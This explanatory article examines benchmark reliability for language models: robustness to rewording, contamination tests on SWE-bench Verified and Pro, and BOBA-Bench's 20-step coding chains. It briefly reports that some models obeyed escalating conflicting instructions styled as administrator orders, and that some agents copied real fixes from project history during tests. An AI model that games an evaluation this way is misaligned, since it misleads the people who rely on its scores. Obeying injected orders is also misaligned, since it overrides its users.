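The paper's headline result is a performance drop of up to about 21%, which came from padding the questions given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% from typos on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The paper also always uses the worst change in each category, which makes the losses look bigger than a typical user would see.

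Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning raised its accuracy but did little for its robustness. Under the most damaging word-level changes, it lost 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without. Small losses can still matter when someone uses a benchmark to choose between models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. For each question, they calculated the fraction of versions that the model solved. Their brittleness score is the share of total variance that arises within questions rather than between them. Model A from earlier, which always fails the same task, would score 0%, and Model B, whose failures are spread evenly, would score 100%. Most open-weight models scored around 50%, and the commercial ones scored above 25%.

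These scores probably exaggerate the effect of wording. The team ran each version only once, so the scores can't distinguish a model that makes random errors from one that is sensitive to typos. The team therefore calls the estimate an upper bound.

### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

Most studies apply each change at a single strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses up to five. It turns the same 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests in seven families. Six families keep the original answer: paraphrase, typos, formatting, irrelevant context, padding with related material, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so a model should decline or point out the problem.

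Golsefid defined a model's collapse point in a family as the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unchanged problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the unchanged problems, so its threshold was about 78%. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under paraphrase, typos, formatting, irrelevant context or padding. The weaker GPT-4o mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant context.

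All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, which escalate from a gentle hint at the wrong operation to text made to look like an administrator's order. The two stronger models collapsed only at the final level. Whether this is a failure of mathematics is debatable, since a model that follows such an order may still be able to solve the problem. But it matters to anyone who gives a model documents written by strangers.

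Results on unanswerable questions were more uneven. Models flagged missing information 92% to 95% of the time. But the three commercial models flagged impossible premises, such as a class of 10 pupils where 12 wear glasses, only 7% to 8% of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model and the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, flagged impossible premises 47% of the time.

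Golsefid's instructions asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models objected readily to missing information. Perhaps they did so because they couldn't finish a calculation with a quantity missing, as they could with an impossible one. GPT-4o mini graded these responses, and nobody checked a sample of its grades by hand. All four models are well behind current models, so the pattern of weaknesses is more useful than the percentages.

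### Changed programs

In CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, a model has to predict a function's output for a given input. Variants are easy to create because a tester can get the correct answer by running the code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tried ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. Separately, they rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, for example by swapping "for" and "while" loops or inserting code that never runs. They also replaced the variable names with common but unrelated ones.

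| Model | Original | New inputs | Programs with every input right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same score on the original benchmark, but GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points or more under every change, while Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed. A buyer who saw only the original scores would have had no reason to prefer either model. GPT-5.2's mistakes also cluster on certain programs, as GPT-4o's did on certain τ-bench tasks. It got all ten new inputs right for more programs than the roughly 10% expected if its errors were independent.

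In a second experiment, Spiess and colleagues tried a longer prompt that told the models to track data types and report any error the code would raise. GPT-5.2 then scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap vanished only because the original score fell. Some of the loss came from the model predicting errors that would not occur, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

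GPT-5.2 therefore scored 99% only when the program, input and prompt were all in their published form. Changing any of them lowered its score to between 76% and 80%. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove memorization. Oddly, the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano did much better on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suspect that compressing the model made it less prone to overfitting. The study ran all the models on their default settings, so the amount of reasoning they did before answering may also have differed.

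The same study shows how an unclear instruction can make a model seem to lack a skill. Some new inputs made a program crash, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time with the original prompt, which was a request for a value with no mention of errors. When the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, the figure rose to 81%.

### Altered riddles and SimpleBench

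In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize, and the contestant does better by switching. If the doors are made of glass, the contestant can see the prize and the advice no longer applies. A model that still recommends switching has answered the original puzzle instead of the variant.

This is the purest form of the altered-condition test. The altered version is easier than the original, so extra difficulty can't explain a failure. Models probably fail because their training text contains the classic version thousands of times, nearly always with the same answer. Such mistakes still caused some of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

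A model that fails an altered riddle may be treating the odd detail as a slip and answering the question it thinks the user meant, since people often misquote riddles. This habit helps on typo tests, where the model should ignore small departures from the expected text. But a model also has to work out which departures matter, so success on misspelled questions doesn't predict success on altered riddles.

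SimpleBench contains trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. When SimpleBench was new, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7% and people scored 83.7%. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%.

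Models have since caught up, and the claim on the benchmark's own page that people beat every model is now crossed out. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists scores copied from the leaderboard on September 8, 2026: 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Tabbit marks these as unverified, so they are less reliable than the older figures.

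The human score is too imprecise to tell whether Claude Fable 5.1 or the average person is ahead. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, more than the 2.9-point gap between the model and the human average. The real margin is wider, since nine people may not be typical. SimpleBench also has no original versions of its questions for comparison, so it can show that models now handle many trick questions, but not how much a particular trick lowers their scores.

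### How to read a drop

Before calculating anything, a tester should check that the variants are as hard as the originals, with similar numbers, as many steps and about the same length. If they can't be matched exactly, the tester can measure the difference and allow for it, as Długosz and colleagues did with large numbers.

The choice of questions can also create a drop even when the variants are no harder than the originals. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question, and a tester keeps only the ones it has just solved. Its score on those is 100%. On variants of equal difficulty it will get about 90%, but the same ten-point drop would appear if the tester repeated the original questions. Choosing variants because models fail them has a similar effect.

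The comparison itself should be paired, which means looking at each original together with its own variant. Suppose a tester writes one variant for each of 200 questions, and a model answers both sets:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 158 | 18 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 18 |

The model solved 176 originals (88%) and 164 variants (82%), a drop of 6 points. In 176 pairs it got both questions right or both wrong, so those pairs don't show a change in either direction. In the other 24, it lost 18 questions that it had solved in the original wording and gained 6 that it hadn't. If wording made no difference, a loss and a gain would be equally likely in each of these 24 pairs. A fair coin tossed 24 times splits at least as unevenly as 18 to 6 about 2.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Spiess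 and colleagues used for their rewritten programs.

A confidence interval shows how big the drop might be. With L questions lost, G gained and n pairs, the standard error is

SE = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is √(24 − 144/200)/200, or 2.4 points. The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3 to 10.7 points. If the tester had treated the two scores as separate samples, the interval would have run from about −1 to 13, and the result would have looked inconclusive. Pairing helps because most of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others, and those differences cancel out within a pair.

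Even so, 200 questions give a wide interval. To narrow it to two points either way, the tester would need about 1,100 pairs with the same rate of disagreement. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that standard formulas usually understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, so the lower limit of 1.3 may be too high.

Variants of one question, like repeated attempts at one task, are not independent, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* calculates its intervals by resampling its 100 templates rather than its 1,000 questions. Anyone who tests many models also has to allow for false alarms, because at the usual 5% threshold about one model in twenty will show a significant change even when its performance has not really changed.

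Running the original 200 questions a second time shows how much of the disagreement is random. If that run also flips about 24 answers, but with roughly equal numbers lost and gained, the model is inconsistent whatever the wording, though the net loss of 12 would still need an explanation. If it flips almost none, the changes to the questions caused nearly all 24 flips.

The last step is to give people both versions, with different people seeing each version of a question so that nobody can reuse an answer. If their accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 2, the model's extra loss is 6 − 2 = 4 points. The standard errors combine to √(2.4² + 2²), or about 3.1, so the interval for the extra loss runs from about −2 to 10. The model did worse on the variants, but this test can't show that its accuracy fell more than people's did. Showing that would take more questions and more participants.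 Most studies of variants don't test people at all.

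## Ruling out leaked answers and training aimed at the test

When a model does worse on variants that are no harder than the originals, its training may have given it a head start on the originals. That can happen in three ways:

- The training data contained the test questions or their answers, and the model memorised them. Only this is contamination in the strict sense.
- The training data contained close copies of the questions, such as paraphrases, translations or versions with new numbers.
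- The developers looked at the benchmark and built training tasks of the same kind, none of which matches a test question.

A model tested on the problem about Ava's pens might have trained on that exact problem, on the version about Omar, or on ten thousand newly written problems about shopping and change. The ten thousand problems would teach it some arithmetic, so its higher score would reflect a real skill, though perhaps one limited mostly to shopping problems.

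### Searching the training data

Developers can look for test questions in their own data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia compared its post-training examples with every question in 30 benchmarks. Software shortlisted the most likely matches, and a language model judged each one. Nvidia removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, including 5,878 meant for reinforcement learning. The removed examples matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the total. Memorising all of those questions could have raised the model's accuracy across the 30 benchmarks by at most 6 points, although its score on a single benchmark could have risen more.

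*IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and similar devices, describes removing the overlapping questions from the tests instead. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for traces of the benchmark in the model. Many methods rely on models assigning higher probability to text they have trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three statistical detectors, and none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had trained on. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaRA* that reinforcement learning makes detection harder because it rewards whole attempts instead of teaching the model to predict particular words.

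### Writing a fresh test to the same recipe

A tester can also write new questions in the style of the old ones, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of word problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. People wrote the new test, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems, without help from language models. The team matched the new problems to the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

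The new problems seem to have matched the old GSM8K problems well. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15-minute sessions, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral consistently lost accuracy, but the strongest models of the time lost almost none. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough that leaked answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data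 for that model alone. Even the models that dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. One mathematics model dropped more than most even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or saved several versions of a model during training and released the one with the best benchmark score. Choosing a version this way can inflate the score even if the model never trains on a test question.

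A fresh test like GSM1k can reveal this inflation, but it can't detect gains from training on thousands of problems in the benchmark's style, because that training would raise scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

### What SWE-bench Verified tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a reported problem, called an issue, that a programmer has already fixed. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It isn't shown the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and have to keep passing, which catches changes that break something that worked before.

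Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, lists scores reported by the models' developers up to September 2026, the highest being 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

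Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, found that it mostly consists of simple bug fixes in well-known projects. They rated its contamination risk high because the code, issues and fixes are all public.

### Asking for details a model could not work out

If a model gives correct details about a task that could not be inferred from the question, the task was probably in its training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked them to name a file that the real fix had changed. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten on SWE-bench Verified.

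| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues with no file path or import statement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues in the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

A model can score high here without remembering a fix. A programmer who knows a project well can often guess which file is at fault, and o3 was right about half the time on projects outside the benchmark. The lower scores on newer issues from the same projects are better evidence of memory, but they could have other causes. OpenAI selected the Verified issues partly for clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess. The newer issues appeared after the benchmark, but not necessarily after the models' training data was collected, so the models may have seen some of those too.

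In another test, Liang and colleagues showed models the lines of code just before a fix and asked them to continue. The continuation exactly matched at least one part of the real fix in 12% to 32% of tasks, depending on the model. These figures probably overestimate recall, because a model could produce an obvious one-line fix without having memorized it.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to models one piece at a time, and human experts checked the replies for details the models had not yet been given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks. That includes tasks where a model named only an affected file or piece of code, which it might have guessed. On more than 18% of tasks, models recalled the fix itself or details of the hidden tests, which are harder to guess.

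A model that has memorized an answer might have been able to solve the task without it. When a model fails to recite an answer, the answer may still have been in its training data, since a different prompt might have brought it out.

### Disguising the project

Chen and colleagues disguised the projects to find out how much familiarity raises scores. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each bug. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Software translated the agent's commands back to the real names, and the researchers used the original tests to grade the result.

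| Model | Original | Disguised | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's result comes from only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6 to 7 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 2 points or less. The agents also took many more steps, mostly to find their way around the code.

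Odd names like LedgerSuite may have made the disguised tasks harder even for a model that had not memorised them. To check this, Chen and colleagues used tasks newer than the model, which it could not have memorised. These came from *SWE-rebench* (2025), which automatically collects recent coding tasks from GitHub. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of 110 such tasks both with and without the disguise.

That is only weak evidence that familiarity is the explanation, because the model solved just 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the tasks reduced the number it solved by about a quarter. A quarter of 19 is fewer than five tasks, and a test this small could easily have missed a drop of that size.

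Comparing scores by date can be misleading. In the same figures, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% on the old tasks to 17.3% on the new ones, but the new tasks came from other projects and may have been much harder. Comparing disguised and undisguised versions of the same tasks avoids that problem.

The disguise also removes some useful knowledge. A programmer who already knows Django, a widely used web framework and one of the 12 projects, will fix problems in it faster, and so will a model. That familiarity helps a company that uses Django but mostly doesn't help one with its own private code.

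### Why OpenAI withdrew the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the issue at all. In one task, the original fix solved three problems and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one.

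Faults like these understate a model's ability by rejecting correct work. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing only about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the programmers had in mind, and some of the faults may be less serious than the auditors thought, but memory of the original fixes would help most on these tasks.

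OpenAI had seen this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called edit_only that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three reproduced specific details of some fixes or issues. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI gave examples like this but didn't say how many tasks were affected.

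The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, so it was likely to miss tests that are too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. It also cites a review of 251 fixes by an older agent on SWE-bench, in which the issue text had given away the complete solution in about a third of cases. A score on a faulty benchmark can therefore be too low or too high.

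### SWE-bench Pro and its private tasks

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its tasks are larger, with fixes that average 107 lines of code across four files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes two defences against contamination. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which place conditions on reusing the code and should discourage companies from training on it. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. When OpenAI tested models for leaked knowledge of SWE-bench Pro, they also produced some details of its tasks, but less often, and none reproduced a complete fix.

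Models do worse on the private tasks. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Leakage on the public tasks could explain this, but so could harder private code. Comparing models helps, because harder tasks should hurt all of them. Morph copied these later scores from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Points lost |
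|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that something about the public tasks favoured it. But the private scores have margins of error of about six points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Outsiders also have to trust the owner of a private test. Scale is now mostly part of Meta, which makes Muse Spark, and some of Scale's staff joined Meta's AI group. Outsiders can't check whether anyone who trained the model had seen the tasks, or whether the tasks are sound.

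OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models were not the only reason. Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 itself at 41.8%, so the way Scale runs the test must matter a great deal. Some models also found the answers during the test, because the projects came with their full history of changes, including the real fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes preventing this by deleting the later history before a run.

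According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in June 2026 because models were copying fixes. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, then rose from 65 to 76 points on the company's coding index.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Scale's benchmark on July 8 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Its AI-assisted audit had flagged 27% of the public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34%. In one task, the description specified a single space where the hidden test required two. OpenAI named no replacement this time and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. Scale released a checked set of 642 public tasks in September, according to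 Morph.

### What each check can detect

| Check | Can detect | Other possible causes of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | Test questions and close copies | Mistakes by the software or model that judges matches |
| Questions newer than the model | A score that depended on memorised answers or close copies | Newer questions may be harder |
| Fresh test to the same recipe | The same, and choosing the version that scores best | The match in difficulty may be poor |
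| Asking for details the model could not work out | Memorised answers | Good guesses |
| Private test set | A score that depended on public questions | Private questions may be harder |

None of these checks can isolate the effect of training on tasks built to resemble the benchmark. Such training also raises scores on new or private tasks of the same kind, so a model that passes every check may still do much worse when the format changes.

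### Whether companies model their training on benchmarks

Sutskever said that companies take inspiration from benchmarks when they choose what to train on. The market for RL environments offers some support. More than 35 companies sell them, and coding environments are the most in demand, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever.)

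Kourabi and Patel describe a way of making coding environments that closely follows SWE-bench. Software searches GitHub for changes that came with tests, and keeps those where at least one test fails before the change and passes after it. Their example is SWE-rebench, which narrowed 450,000 proposed changes to 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, nearly fifty times the number in SWE-bench Verified. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire failed startups just for their private code. SWE-bench Pro's private set uses the same kind of code.

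Developers also use benchmarks to make decisions during training. The *Nemotron 3.5* report acknowledges that Nvidia uses the benchmarks it checked for leaks to monitor training and choose which version of a model to keep. *SWE-rebench* says that teams often tune the software around a coding agent, such as its prompts and retries, on parts of SWE-bench.

But training tasks and benchmark tasks could look alike even if neither was copied from the other. Reinforcement learning and coding benchmarks both need tasks that a program can grade, and bug fixes with tests are an obvious source. Companies also buy environments with plain commercial uses. They pay about $20,000 for a working imitation of a website such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these to train an agent that uses websites.

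The lower scores on SWE-bench Pro's private tasks don't settle the matter either. Those tasks have the same format as the public ones, so training aimed at the format should help with both. The lower scores are therefore better evidence of leakage, or of familiarity with the public projects, than of the practice Sutskever described.

There is good evidence that training tasks resemble benchmark tasks and that developers consult benchmark scores during training. Only the developers' internal records could show whether they chose the tasks because of the benchmarks. The motive makes little difference to someone choosing a model. If a model has practised on thousands of tasks with one clear issue, one fix and a set of tests, its score on more such tasks is weaker evidence of how well it will do work that looks different.

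### How much of the gap remains without leakage

Three results suggest a remaining gap of roughly zero to five points for strong models on tests where the skill and format stay the same. The strongest models of 2024 lost almost nothing on GSM1k. GPT-5.4-mini lost 11 points when Chen and colleagues disguised familiar projects but nothing on newer tasks, though that result rests on only 19 successes. On the previously unpublished questions of Humanity's First Exam, rewording changed the top models' scores by at most 4.5 points.

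Leakage also explains only part of most high scores. The four models in the disguise experiment kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores, so most of their successes did not depend on recognising the project. If the odd names made the tasks harder, the models may be able to solve even more without recognising the project.

Leaked answers can't explain why models fail unpublished questions, such as those on Humanity's First Exam, or why they succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also can't explain Sutskever's example of the two bugs. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro don't measure that kind of failure, because each task ends after a single fix.

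## Testing coding agents over a series of changes

SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks grade a single patch, or set of changes to a project's code, by testing whether the new behaviour works and whether existing behaviour still works. Brand and Denain explain that the tasks come only from accepted changes that also modified the project's tests, so every task has tests to grade against.

Grading ends after the tests run, but work on the code usually continues. Nobody has to extend the patch, so the agent loses no points for code that works but is hard to change. A patch with a mistake that no test covers still counts as a success. The agent also starts every task from code that people wrote, so the score doesn't measure how well it builds on its own code.

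### How BOBA-Bench works

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested agents that had to keep building on their own code. They made 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Software searched each project's history in order for changes the developers had made to both the code and its tests. A change became a request if its new tests failed before the change and passed after it.

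Claude Opus 4.8 used the tests to write the instructions for each request, without seeing the developers' solution. Models from three companies then compared the instructions with the tests, and the instructions were rewritten until all three accepted the same text. A chain stayed in the benchmark only if the developers' code passed every test at every step.

The median request changes 73 lines in three files, compared with seven lines in one file for SWE-bench Verified. After the first request in a chain, about 73% of requests use something, such as a function, that an earlier request introduced.

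The agent receives each request in a new conversation, along with the project as it stood after the previous request. It can edit the code, run it and write its own tests, and it decides when the work is ready to submit. Hidden tests then check whether the code meets the new request and all earlier ones. The agent is never shown the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

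### How many chains the agents finished

Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. In the table, "passes at the end" means the project passes all the tests after request 20. "No failure at any step" also requires that every request passed when the agent submitted it and that nothing broke along the way.

| Model | Passes at the end | No failure at any step | At least one of eight attempts passes at the end |
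|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% |

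On average, the agents finished 51% of chains, although they completed about 95% of requests when given one at a time on correct code. Cuadron and Gupta report that agents completed only 66% to 84% of the requests inside the chains. These percentages understate how well the agents handled individual requests, because a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request is still failing. Agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests.

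Failures cluster in particular chains and at particular requests, as they did on some of the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains and all ten passed on 46. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of each would be less than one. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance.

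Memorized code doesn't seem to explain the ranking. Nearly all the code is older than the models, and three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word. But they did not finish measurably more chains in the projects they had memorized. The margins of error are wide, however.

### How much of the loss is arithmetic

Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of failing each request, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is

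0.96^20 = 0.44, or 44%.

The figure is 82% after five requests and 66% after ten. An agent would need a failure rate of about 0.5% per request to have a 90% chance of completing 20 requests without a failure.

This compounding explains almost all of the "no failure at any step" column. Cuadron and Gupta measured how often each model had its first failure at a given request, which was between 3% and 6%, and raised the success rate to the 20th power. This predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would get through 56.8% of chains without a failure, and on first attempts it got through 55.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the predicted figure is 28.7% and the actual one is 27.5%. The prediction was never more than 2.9 points too high, although the failure rate rose along the chain for some models. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five.

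The gap between 95% and 51% is less surprising than it looks. An agent with a constant 95% success rate on each request would get through only 36% of chains without a failure, even if its earlier code never made later requests harder. The measured rate is higher, at 51%, because agents sometimes repair an earlier failure before the chain ends.

Compounding also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. A model that re-ran doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or 17%, to tests that were stricter than the instructions or in conflict with them. OpenAI had warned of this problem in tests taken from real projects, which developers write to check one particular change. If 17% of an agent's failures were unfair in this way, a measured failure rate of 5% would drop to about 4.2%, and the agent's chance of completing a chain without a failure would rise from 36% to 43%.

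### What an unnoticed mistake does to the next request

A chain with broken code has already failed the "no failure at any step" test, so building on that code can't lower the score. It instead makes later requests more likely to fail and the agent less likely to recover by the end.

In an earlier set of runs, agents failed 22% to 30% of the requests that came right after an unnoticed mistake. On code that had passed its tests, they failed 4% to 17%. Part of this difference arises because hard requests tend to come together. To remove it, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests again, starting from the developers' correct code:

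| Model | Failed on developers' correct code | Failed on the agent's broken code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

An unnoticed mistake roughly doubled the failure rate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and more than quadrupled it for Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5's increase could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −2 to 20 points. These counts include only failures of the new request's own tests, so the original mistake isn't counted twice.

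Most mistakes also stayed in the code. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within a request or two.

The same agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers' code when both had passed the tests. Across eleven models, scores on the agents' own code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and averaged 1 point worse. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that unnoticed mistakes, rather than badly written code, cause the trouble.

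Two choices may make agent code look slightly better than it is. The comparison could use only places where the agent had completed every earlier request, with retries, which leaves out some of the hardest projects. The researchers also removed 14 chains in which a model failed a test on its own code but passed it on the developers' code, reasoning that such a test depended on details the instructions hadn't asked for. That is a fair reason to drop a test, but it also removes cases that would have counted against agent code.

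### How agents break their own earlier work

A regression is a change that breaks something that worked before. When a language model labelled the failures, regressions were the most common kind of first failure for every model tested, at 37% to 55%. These labels are rough, since two models labelling an earlier set of failures agreed only 55% of the time. The test results alone give a similar figure. In 44% of first failures, at least one test that had passed before now failed. In 85% of those cases, the agent broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed.

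In one case, GPT-5.6 was working on Cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them had to create a command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6's code did this correctly. Request 9, which GPT-5.6 handled in a new conversation, asked for all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the decorators had only just been added, decided there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and rewrote them. The new test passed, but a decorator used alone no longer created a command, and two tests from request 8 failed.

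A benchmark that checked only the new behaviour would have accepted this patch. SWE-bench also requires old tests to keep passing, but it would reject the patch only if those tests covered request 8.

An agent that remembered writing the decorators might have kept the old behaviour. In earlier runs with one continuous conversation per chain, Claude Fable 5 completed all 20 requests without a failure in 66% of chains, compared with 36% when each request started a new conversation. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

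### Why agents don't notice

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). An agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

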